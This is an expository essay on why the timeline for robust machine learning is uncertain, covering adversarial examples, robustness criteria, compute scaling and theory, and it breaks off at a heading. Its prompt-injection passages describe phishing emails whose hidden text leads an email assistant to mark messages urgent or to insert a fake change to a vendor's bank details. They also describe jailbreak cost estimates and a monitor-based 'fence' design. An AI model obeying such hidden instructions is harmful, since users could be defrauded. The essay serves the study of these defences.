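# When Will Machine Learning Systems Be Reliably Robust? Why the Timeline Is Uncertain

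## What robustness means and how its achievement could be judged

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least 2004, and none of them can give a dependable date for solving it. People already use these systems for work in which failures have consequences. An AI model that manages a user's email is now an ordinary consumer product, and Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, advises readers against letting it send messages without their approval. Much of the difficulty in predicting when such systems will be robust enough to rely on is technical, but some of it arises because researchers use the word "robust" for several different achievements, which could come years apart, and some may never come.

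### How a trained model fails

A machine learning model gets its rules from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. To train an image classifier, developers collect many pictures with labels such as "cat" or "dog" and run them in batches through a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to bring the function's answers closer to the labels. The model ends up with whatever patterns happened to separate the cat pictures from the dog pictures, and these patterns often carry over to new material. According to CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably sort colour ones as well, but it cannot give the right answer for a picture of a fish.

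The fish is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives in use. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives a milder example, in which no one intends any harm. A model is trained to recognize traffic signs from pictures taken where it rarely snows, and is then used on the same signs in heavy snow.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each photograph's pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. The changes averaged about 0.65% of the full range of pixel brightness, too little for a person to notice, and AlexNet labelled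 the altered pictures "ostrich". Random noise does much less damage. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still read about half of them correctly after random noise had made them hardly legible to people, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Ordinary testing therefore gives little warning of the problem, because the inputs that a deliberate search finds easily almost never occur by chance.

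*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect of such small changes to simple addition. If a linear model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, shifting every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction hurts most moves the output by ε*mn*. Each shift is invisible, but a picture has thousands of pixels, so the sum can be large. The paper also reports an early success for adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it so that it learns to resist them. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% on inputs altered by the kind of attack used in training. When the model still misclassified altered inputs, its average confidence was 81.4%.

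Language models have their own kind of failure, in which text hidden from the user manipulates their output. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both the human recipient and the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. The recipient sees what looks like routine internal correspondence with an attachment, while the assistant also processes hidden text that can make it present the message as urgent. In another of Barracuda's cases, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority item changing a vendor's payment details.

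In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and writes an input that gets a language model to give help its developer has forbidden. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly separate the two by whether the attacker uses the system directly or controls something it reads. Developers use safeguards against both, which are measures inside or around a model meant to stop harmful use or behaviour.

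Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open research question whether anyone can build a capable model that provably keeps instructions separate from data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that some injections would probably work even against such a model.

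### What a claim of robustness has to state

An attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image can always change a classifier's answer, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants to achieve. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, discusses each part in detail. An attacker might want to get one particular email past a filter or to make the filter useless. An attacker with a full copy of the model can calculate the most damaging input, while an outsider has to send queries and learn from the replies. Biggio and Roli treat the attacker with full knowledge as the worst case for testing.

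Distribution shift involves no attacker, but claims of robustness to it need a similar statement. Ben Braiek and Khomh call a model robust only relative to a specified range of input changes and a permitted loss of performance. The permitted loss depends on the task, and they would allow a much larger loss for a spam filter than for a model that supports clinical decisions.

Once researchers have a threat model, they can measure a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly when each is altered as harmfully as the threat model allows. Testers can only apply the strongest attacks they have, so a published figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Certified robustness removes this uncertainty with a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit changes the model's answer, even one produced by an attack that nobody has invented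 yet. However, the limits are narrow. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites a leading 2022 method that certified 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When the limit was tripled, the figure fell to 54.6%, even though the changes were still invisible to people.

Biggio and Roli date the field's first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past simple learned filters and leave the message readable. From 2005 spammers put their text into images. Filter makers began to extract the text, and spammers then obscured the images. In 2013 a result by Szegedy and colleagues shifted attention to image classifiers. Researchers then proposed many defences, many of which later failed. Language models became a serious target from 2022, when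 researchers found that one was still exploitable after significant adversarial training. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers were still consistently finding ways round the safeguards of the leading models, although developers could usually fix a flaw once they heard of it.

### Four criteria of success

Suppose a laboratory announces that its system is truly robust. At least four different standards could lie behind the announcement.

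One criterion is human-level robust accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed public test. The usual benchmark for images is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with a threat model that lets the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its brightness range. The best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74%, whereas the best classifiers get almost all the unaltered pictures right. In a small study by the same team, people scored about 90% on the altered pictures. Human accuracy is a clear target but a slightly flawed one, because people lost their 10% mostly on pictures the attack had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model that classified pictures exactly as humans do would lose the same points. The benchmark also tests only one threat model, so a classifier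 could reach 90% on it and still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a patch on the object.

A mathematical guarantee is stricter than testing because it rules out every attack of the kind it specifies, which no set of test cases can do. But a proof about small pixel changes gives no protection against a rotated picture, and a proof about software holds only as far as the real system matches the formal description.

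Security engineers often settle for less than proof and compare the resources needed to break a mechanism with those of likely attackers. An AI system meets this criterion if reliably defeating its safeguards takes more expert time, computing or money than real attackers have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the requirement in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber attacks. Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. It calls this result "not a certificate of safety",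 since the figures assume a low-effort attacker and an expert would probably find more ways past the safeguards.

Other testers measure how many hours an attack takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says its specialists needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next. Neither dollars nor hours are enough to judge robustness, because one also has to know what the attacker stands to gain. A criminal group could easily spend an amount that would deter a bored teenager.

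*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from FAR.AI, proposed the loosest standard. It counts adversarial robustness as solved if systems "cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes", and it attaches probabilities to when, if ever, that will happen. The bar is deliberately low. A system would pass even if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. They could even divert most of its resources for a while, provided that they caused no lasting harm and eventually ran out of such tricks. The standard's drawback is that it depends on consequences, which vary with where the model is deployed. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk because it varies too much between applications.

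### The criteria applied to an email agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. For example, an agent that summarises a user's email might also be able to send messages and fetch web pages. An attacker could send an email that instructs the agent to send the user's account number to an outside address. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed agents of this type. A trusted planner fixes the steps of the task before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a monitor then allows or refuses each use of a tool. Dongol's remedy is a "fence": as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use.

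The guarantee compares the fenced agent with a hypothetical agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose language model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Dongol's computer-checked proof shows that an attacker can learn nothing from the fenced agent that the hypothetical one would not also reveal. This allows disclosures the user wants. If the user has told the agent to send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who injects "send your calendar" learns nothing they could not learn by requesting a meeting. The guarantee rules out leaking a password reset code, because the hypothetical agent would never send one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker cannot observe the timing of the agent's steps.

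The fenced agent passes the test of mathematical guarantee, but it cannot reply to an email after reading it because the sending tool is behind the fence. A monitor that refused every action would also pass, as Dongol points out, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job. User approval is a less restrictive alternative. If the user approves the next message whatever its content, though, an injected message can use up that approval. The user has to approve the exact text, and even then an attacker who can measure the timing of the replies may learn something.

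If this agent receives the invoice email from Barracuda's collection and the language model obeys the hidden text, the user reads in the summary that a vendor has new bank details and pays the attacker. No private data has leaked, so the theorem still holds. Dongol's proof covers leaks but not hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act wrongly without disclosing anything. The same agent fails badly when judged by attack cost, because the attack takes little more than writing an email. Even a model that took $14,000 to defeat would poorly protect a company that pays larger invoices than that, and the attacker could reuse the method on other customers until the developer fixed the vulnerability.

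An agent might do very well on a benchmark of hidden instructions, but the benchmark would test only known attacks. Human performance is also an odd standard here, because a person never sees the hidden text and so can't be fooled by it, but may still open a malicious attachment.

FAR.AI's criterion gives yet another result, which depends on where the agent is installed. An agent in a small firm can pass despite the invoice fraud, because a stolen payment is a bounded loss. The same software might fail if it were installed across a government, or in millions of inboxes where one message would work on every copy. A 2023 forecast that email agents would be robust by the end of 2026 would be right about leaks from an agent of Dongol's design but wrong about how hard that agent is to deceive. If the forecast named no criterion, nobody could judge whether it was right.

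## What each gain in image-classifier robustness costs in computing power

Researchers have measured robustness more thoroughly on CIFAR-10 than on any other set of inputs. They have tested nearly a hundred published defences on the same pictures, with the same 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel, so results from different years are comparable. They also know roughly how much computing power it took to train the best models, so they can estimate how much more today's methods would need to match people. The estimates run from several thousand times the present amount to far more than anyone could supply.

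### How adversarial training works

The models at the top of the CIFAR-10 rankings all rely on adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for network settings that make the average error on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for settings that keep the average error small after an attacker has altered each picture as harmfully as the rules allow:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

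Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the picture, which alters no pixel value by more than 8/255. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label. The trainer chooses θ to keep the loss small even when the attacker chooses δ to make it large.

Nobody can solve the attacker's half exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with a short search. Bartoldson and colleagues started the search from a small random change to the picture. For each pixel, an algorithm works out whether a higher or lower value would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by 2/255 in that direction. It brings any pixel that has passed the 8/255 limit back to the limit. After ten rounds, the network takes one training step on the result. That step changes the network slightly,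 so the next batch of pictures needs a new search.

The search accounts for most of the computation, which can be measured in forward passes, where one forward pass means running a picture through the network once. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass that calculates how to adjust the network. Each of the ten search rounds takes two units, one for a forward pass and one for a smaller backward pass that calculates only how to change the pixels. A further pass on the unaltered picture brings the search to 21 units. The final training step takes six because this recipe compares the network's answers on the altered and unaltered pictures to balance accuracy on both. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary step.

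Robust training also needs many more steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million, counting repeats, drawn from 300 million different pictures made by image generators. The training took just over 10²¹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations by a computer).

This extra computation doesn't guarantee robustness, because the search finds a harmful change to each picture but not necessarily the most harmful one. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and trainers learn how robust the model is only by attacking it.

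### The record from 2018 to 2026

The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs without manual tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's AutoAttack score and also its lowest score from any known attack. The second score matters because developers can fit a defence to AutoAttack without making it more robust in general. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, therefore also invites attacks outsiders have designed for a particular defence.

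An ordinary model on the list classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.0% of altered ones. In 2018 Madry and colleagues reached 44% on altered pictures with adversarial training. By the end of 2019 other teams had raised the record to almost 60% by using a better loss function and additional unlabelled pictures, and in October 2020 a larger network reached 66%. In 2023 Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% by training on 50 million synthetic pictures, and Peng and colleagues reached 71.1% by adjusting the network's design. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%. The record rose by 22 points in the first three years and by eight in the next four.

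The record has hardly changed since. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. With one add-on, the record model scores 75.3% on AutoAttack, but a more suitable attack reduces this to 73.1%, which is lower than the model's score without the add-on.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared them with the best undefended classifier, which gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. The average defended model scores 12 percentage points lower, and the ten most robust average 93.65%. The record model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best undefended one. A company that faces few attacks might reasonably choose an undefended model.

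### What the next gains would cost

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past results, that predicts performance from model size, data or computing power. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, derived one for CIFAR-10 after training 320 models, which took more than 10,000 hours of processor time. They varied the size of the network, the number of search rounds, the loss function and the length of training, and gave some models a million synthetic pictures. They then sorted the runs into 19 bands by training cost, took the best score in each band and fitted a curve:

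accuracy = C × FLOPs^0.01

With an exponent this small, extra computing power raises accuracy very little. Doubling it multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007, which would raise a model from 71% to 71.5%. Ten times the computing power would raise it to 72.7%. The electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the computing power used.

Suppose this law held from Peng and colleagues' 71% to the roughly 90% that people score. The constant C cancels out, and computing power would have to increase by a factor of (90/71)^(1/0.01), or about 2 × 10¹⁰. A small error in the exponent changes this factor by orders of magnitude. If the true exponent is 0.015, the factor is about 7 × 10⁶, and if it is 0.005, the factor is about 4 × 10²⁰.

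The data don't determine the exponent that precisely. The computing power used to train the 320 models spans only about two orders of magnitude, the fit is moderate (R² = 0.76), and Debenedetti and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their best model scored 60.1%, so the starting point of 71% is already outside the range they measured. When they tried to repeat a published training run that had scored 63.6%, they got 59.9% with what they believed was the same set-up. Under their law, closing that gap would take nearly 400 times as much computing power, but some unnoticed detail of the training presumably caused it.

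A power law also has no ceiling, so at some point this one would give accuracies above 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues allowed for a ceiling. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable numbers on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, using image generators of varying quality. From more than 230 combinations of model and data they fitted three laws. For perfect synthetic pictures, as good as real ones, the second law is:

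L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and A and B are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, the loss that remains however much computing power one adds. Its fitted value is 0.48. The team also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy. At that loss, the accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%.

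They estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, a billion times what their record model used. Most of this increase pays for the last few points, as one can see by converting the losses from the second law into accuracies:

| Training cost | With synthetic pictures of about today's quality | With perfect synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | about 80% | about 86% |
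| Unlimited | about 84% | about 90% |

With perfect images, reaching 86% would take ten thousand times the record model's computing power, and reaching human level would take 100,000 times more than that. With images like today's, the model would never get past about 84%, so reaching human level this way requires better image generators as well as more computing power. Under the third law, a loss of 0.52 would remain even with perfect images. That converts to about 87%, so no amount of computing power would be enough to reach human level.

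The human score is rough because three members of the research team looked only at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record model, and the calculation assumes that people would get all the others right. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the human viewers agreed on the same wrong answer. Removing the invalid pictures raises both scores, to 79.5% for the model and 96.5% for people, which leaves a gap of 17 points.

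A third way to extrapolate gives a much lower estimate of the computing power needed. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, drew a straight line through the results of earlier published models, including Bartoldson and colleagues'. Each tenfold increase in training computing power went with a gain of about 4.2 points. They did not use the line as a forecast, but extending it gives 90% at a little under 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 9,000 times what the record model used. Debenedetti and colleagues' law gives only about 1.7 points for a tenfold increase at this level. Their limit of a million synthetic pictures may partly explain the difference, since they found that models with such data gained more from extra computing power.

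The main uncertainty is whether the gain in robustness from each tenfold increase in computing power stays constant or shrinks. Existing models can't show which, because none of them used much more than 10²¹ FLOPs, and the projection to 10³⁰ extends nine orders of magnitude further. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, researchers have no agreed rule for how many orders of magnitude they can project such a law accurately.

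Results on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, are also a poor guide to how much computing power robustness takes elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench scores 42.7% under the same pixel limit. It comes from the same work by Wang and colleagues that reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10. Larger models seem to help more against cruder alterations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the share of successful attacks fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. That average covers random changes, geometric masks and corrupted pictures, which are much easier to resist than a change calculated to fool one particular model.

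### From computing power to years

Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that 10³⁰ FLOPs would take 25,000 H100s, a common high-end AI processor, about 3,000 years. The same cluster could do the arithmetic for their record model in about a minute and a half. The largest data centre in *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of statistics by the research group Epoch AI, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the same speed per processor, it would need about 50 years to perform 10³⁰ FLOPs.

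Waiting for more and better processors would be faster than starting now on a fixed cluster. If the available computing power grows fourfold a year, a billionfold increase takes about 15 years. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in computing power for training frontier language models at fivefold a year, and at that rate the increase would take about 13 years. But that rate reflects rapidly rising budgets as well as better hardware. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. A university group with a constant budget gains only from cheaper computing, and performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year.

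The table applies these three rates to the different estimates of the computing power needed to reach 90%. The power laws start from 71% and the other two rows from the record model. The figures are illustrative and assume each trend continues unchanged.

| Basis of the estimate | Increase needed | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through published models | 9 × 10³ | 6 | 10 | 23 |
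| Power law, exponent 0.015 | 7 × 10⁶ | 10 | 17 | 40 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate | 10⁹ | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| Power law, exponent 0.01 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 15 | 26 | 59 |
| Power law, exponent 0.005 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 29 | 52 | 119 |

The first and last estimates of the computing power required differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, but if available computing power grows fivefold a year, the dates they imply are only 23 years apart. The assumed growth rate affects the projected date about as much as the choice of scaling law does.

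The fivefold column is probably too optimistic, even for a well-funded laboratory. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and expects these to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading laboratories have also grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI notes that once they hold most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as total production, unless the industry invests more than the nearly $1 trillion a year it already does.

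A large laboratory, however, could start with far more than 10²¹ FLOPs. Epoch AI estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, half a million times as much as the record CIFAR-10 model. A run of that size on CIFAR-10 would be within a factor of 2,000 of Bartoldson and colleagues' target, and fivefold annual growth would cover the rest in less than five years. But laboratories probably have little reason to spend a frontier training budget on classifying such small images. The record has stood since 2024 while the computing power for frontier models has kept growing, so industry-wide growth is a poor guide to how much computing power researchers will use on this problem.

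### What a new algorithm would change

All these estimates assume that the method stays the same. The constants in the scaling law describe adversarial training of a common network design called WideResNet. A different method would have different constants, and nobody can fit them until someone has invented the method and trained several models with it. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore call for more efficient algorithms and better network designs instead of larger versions of the present ones.

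How much a new algorithm would help depends on which constant it changed. An algorithm that reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the computing power would bring the dates in the fivefold column forward by less than a year and a half, and those in the slowest column by about six years. A larger exponent would help far more. If the exponent in Debenedetti and colleagues' law rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the increase in computing power needed to go from 71% to 90% would fall from a factor of 2 × 10¹⁰ to a factor of about 140,000. In Bartoldson and colleagues' law, a method that reduced E would raise the ceiling, which extra computing power cannot do.

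Better methods have already produced gains that would have required an implausible increase in computing power under a law based on computing power alone. Madry and colleagues reached 44% with a mid-sized WideResNet. In 2024, Cui and colleagues reached 57% with a network of the same size and design, without extra images, by changing the loss function and using other improvements made since 2018. With an exponent of 0.01, the same gain would have required about 2 × 10¹¹ times the computing power. Someone who fitted such a law in 2018 and extended it would have badly underestimated the next six years of progress.

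Two methods from 2026 show how hard it is to judge whether this is happening again. Stalder and colleagues add random noise to each picture and then smooth it with a filter before the network receives it. Combined with adversarial training, this method scored 74.3% on AutoAttack with about 35% of the record model's training compute. On a version of the test that accounts for the randomness, it scored 73.0%, slightly below the record. The saving in compute seems to shrink as models grow. With the filter, a tenfold increase in training compute added 3.25 points instead of 4.2, so if both trends continued, the advantage would disappear at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that some of the benefit, particularly against changes larger than the benchmark allows, comes from the filter obstructing the attacker's search rather than making the network more robust.

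*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained without adversarial training. Its artificial neurons behave like coupled oscillators and pull their neighbours towards agreement, so a disturbance in a few of them tends to die out. Training took on the order of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a thousandth of the computing power used for the record model, and the network scored 76.6% on the randomised version of AutoAttack. However, its accuracy fell to 70.6% on images altered to fool a completely different network, so its true robust accuracy is no higher than that, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may reduce it further.

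Even 70%, if it holds up, would be remarkable, because it would match the best result of early 2023 with a tiny fraction of the computing power. But the method is sensitive to its settings in a way its inventors cannot yet explain. When they raised the dimension of the oscillators from two to four, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose to 92% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They have also not shown how robustness changes as the network and its training data grow, so we cannot estimate how much ten times the computing power would add.

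## What theory says about the limits of robustness

Whether a new algorithm could close the gap depends partly on what any algorithm can achieve. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation even with enough data, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Theorists have since demonstrated each of the first three in artificial problems, but showing that photographs or text resemble those problems is much harder.

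### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the label, which is +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is shifted towards the label by a tiny amount η. A single weak feature is almost useless, but a classifier that averages enough of them cancels out the randomness and is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can reverse the shift in the weak features, making them look exactly like those of the opposite class, but can hardly change the strong feature.

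If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with an error rate of only 1% must get at least four fifths of these right, which means following the weak features against the strong one. After the attack, the other 95% of inputs look just like these, because their weak features now contradict the strong one. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, but they are now wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%.

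More data or computing power would not help, because the conflict between robustness and accuracy lies in the data itself. But robustness reduces accuracy only a little here, since a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a problem with no accurate and robust solution. The main reply, made in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), is that the classes in standard collections of real images are well separated, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. If an attacker can't move any cat picture even halfway to the nearest dog picture, labelling each altered picture by its nearest original always gives the right answer.

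Separation doesn't settle the matter completely, because an altered picture can become ambiguous without coming close to any other picture in the collection, as the invalid pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' human study show. But this ambiguity doesn't explain why today's models score so far below people, or show that defended models must lose accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### How much data robust learning needs

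The simplest problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) has two classes, each a cloud of points around a centre, with the two centres on opposite sides of the origin. Each point has *d* coordinates, each with a lot of random noise. A learner can classify new points with 99% accuracy after seeing one labelled example, which it uses as its estimate of its class's centre. The estimate is poor in every coordinate, but the errors are random and mostly cancel when the learner adds up the evidence from all the coordinates.

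An attacker can change each coordinate in the direction that exploits the learner's error, so that the errors add up. Averaging more examples makes the errors smaller. Schmidt and colleagues proved that about ε²√*d* examples are enough, where *d* is the number of coordinates and ε is the most the attacker can change each one, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows as the square root of *d*. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers, that square root is about 55.

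Applied literally to CIFAR-10, the theorem would raise the number of training pictures needed from 50,000 to about 2.8 million. This figure is only a rough indication, because the theorem gives just a rate of growth for an idealised problem. Bartoldson and colleagues' record model already used 6,000 times the original number of pictures, and it still falls well short of people. A data shortage of the size the theorem implies therefore can't be the only obstacle, unless synthetic pictures are worth far less than real ones.

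The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding erases small changes. A similar rounding step made networks robust with much less data on handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but it would destroy most of the information in a colour photograph.

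Bubeck and colleagues also proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner can usually identify it from a moderate number of examples, because each example rules out some of the bad candidates. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the learner may have to test every candidate, and there can be exponentially many.

### How large a robust network must be

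Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the size of the network. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that small changes to a picture have small effects. For *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, a network with *p* adjustable numbers, or parameters, that fits the examples closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

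√(*nd*/*p*)

For CIFAR-10, *nd* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters could fit the training labels, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about 55. With 10 million parameters the minimum is about 4, and it reaches 1 only at about 154 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

Bubeck and Sellke's proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary. A single function with Lipschitz constant *L* has a chance of at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²) of fitting all *n* examples in *d* dimensions. A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least *nd*/*L*².

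The law also requires that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits them so closely that it is in effect memorising errors. A developer may be able to avoid the bound by stopping training earlier, but not by compressing a large network into a small one, because the bound applies to the small network too.

Later work shows that the bound depends heavily on what is assumed about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops isoperimetry. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, the corresponding bound is only about √(*n*/*p*), which a network with 50,000 parameters could satisfy on CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) uses an intermediate assumption, which allows extreme outputs to be more common than isoperimetry does. The original bound still holds, but only if the parameter count, multiplied by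 a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 3 million, far short of 154 million, and the proven bound is weaker for larger networks.

Bubeck and Sellke speculated that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. They based this range on a guess that photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixel count suggests. Even if the guess is right, size alone may not be enough. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues showing that one simple type of model stays vulnerable at any size. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest networks were already twice the threshold size calculated for 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but they still did not match people's robustness.

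### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to find in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for algorithms that learn by querying averages over the data instead of individual examples, a class that includes the usual methods for training neural networks. In their problem, a simple linear classifier is accurate on ordinary inputs, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. But the number of queries these algorithms need to find one that resists even tiny changes grows exponentially with the size of the input.

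Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to every efficient algorithm by using a problem from cryptography. The classifier has to tell truly random strings of bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a truly random string is almost certainly far from every string it can produce. A classifier that compared each input with all the generator's possible outputs would be right even after large alterations to the input, but this would take far too long.

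In the main construction, a secret key makes the robust classifier quick to run, but a learner without the key can do little better than guess. A modified version adds to each input one extra number that gives away the label. Ordinary classification becomes trivial because the learner only has to read that number, but an attacker can alter it, which leaves the learner with the original cryptographic problem.

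The proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are perfect squares modulo a large number without knowing its prime factors. Cryptographers widely accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A larger limitation is that the result may not apply to photographs. People recognise most altered pictures at a glance, so an efficient and fairly robust way of classifying them exists. Computers might still be unable to learn it efficiently from labelled pictures, but nobody has shown this.

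### Filters around language models

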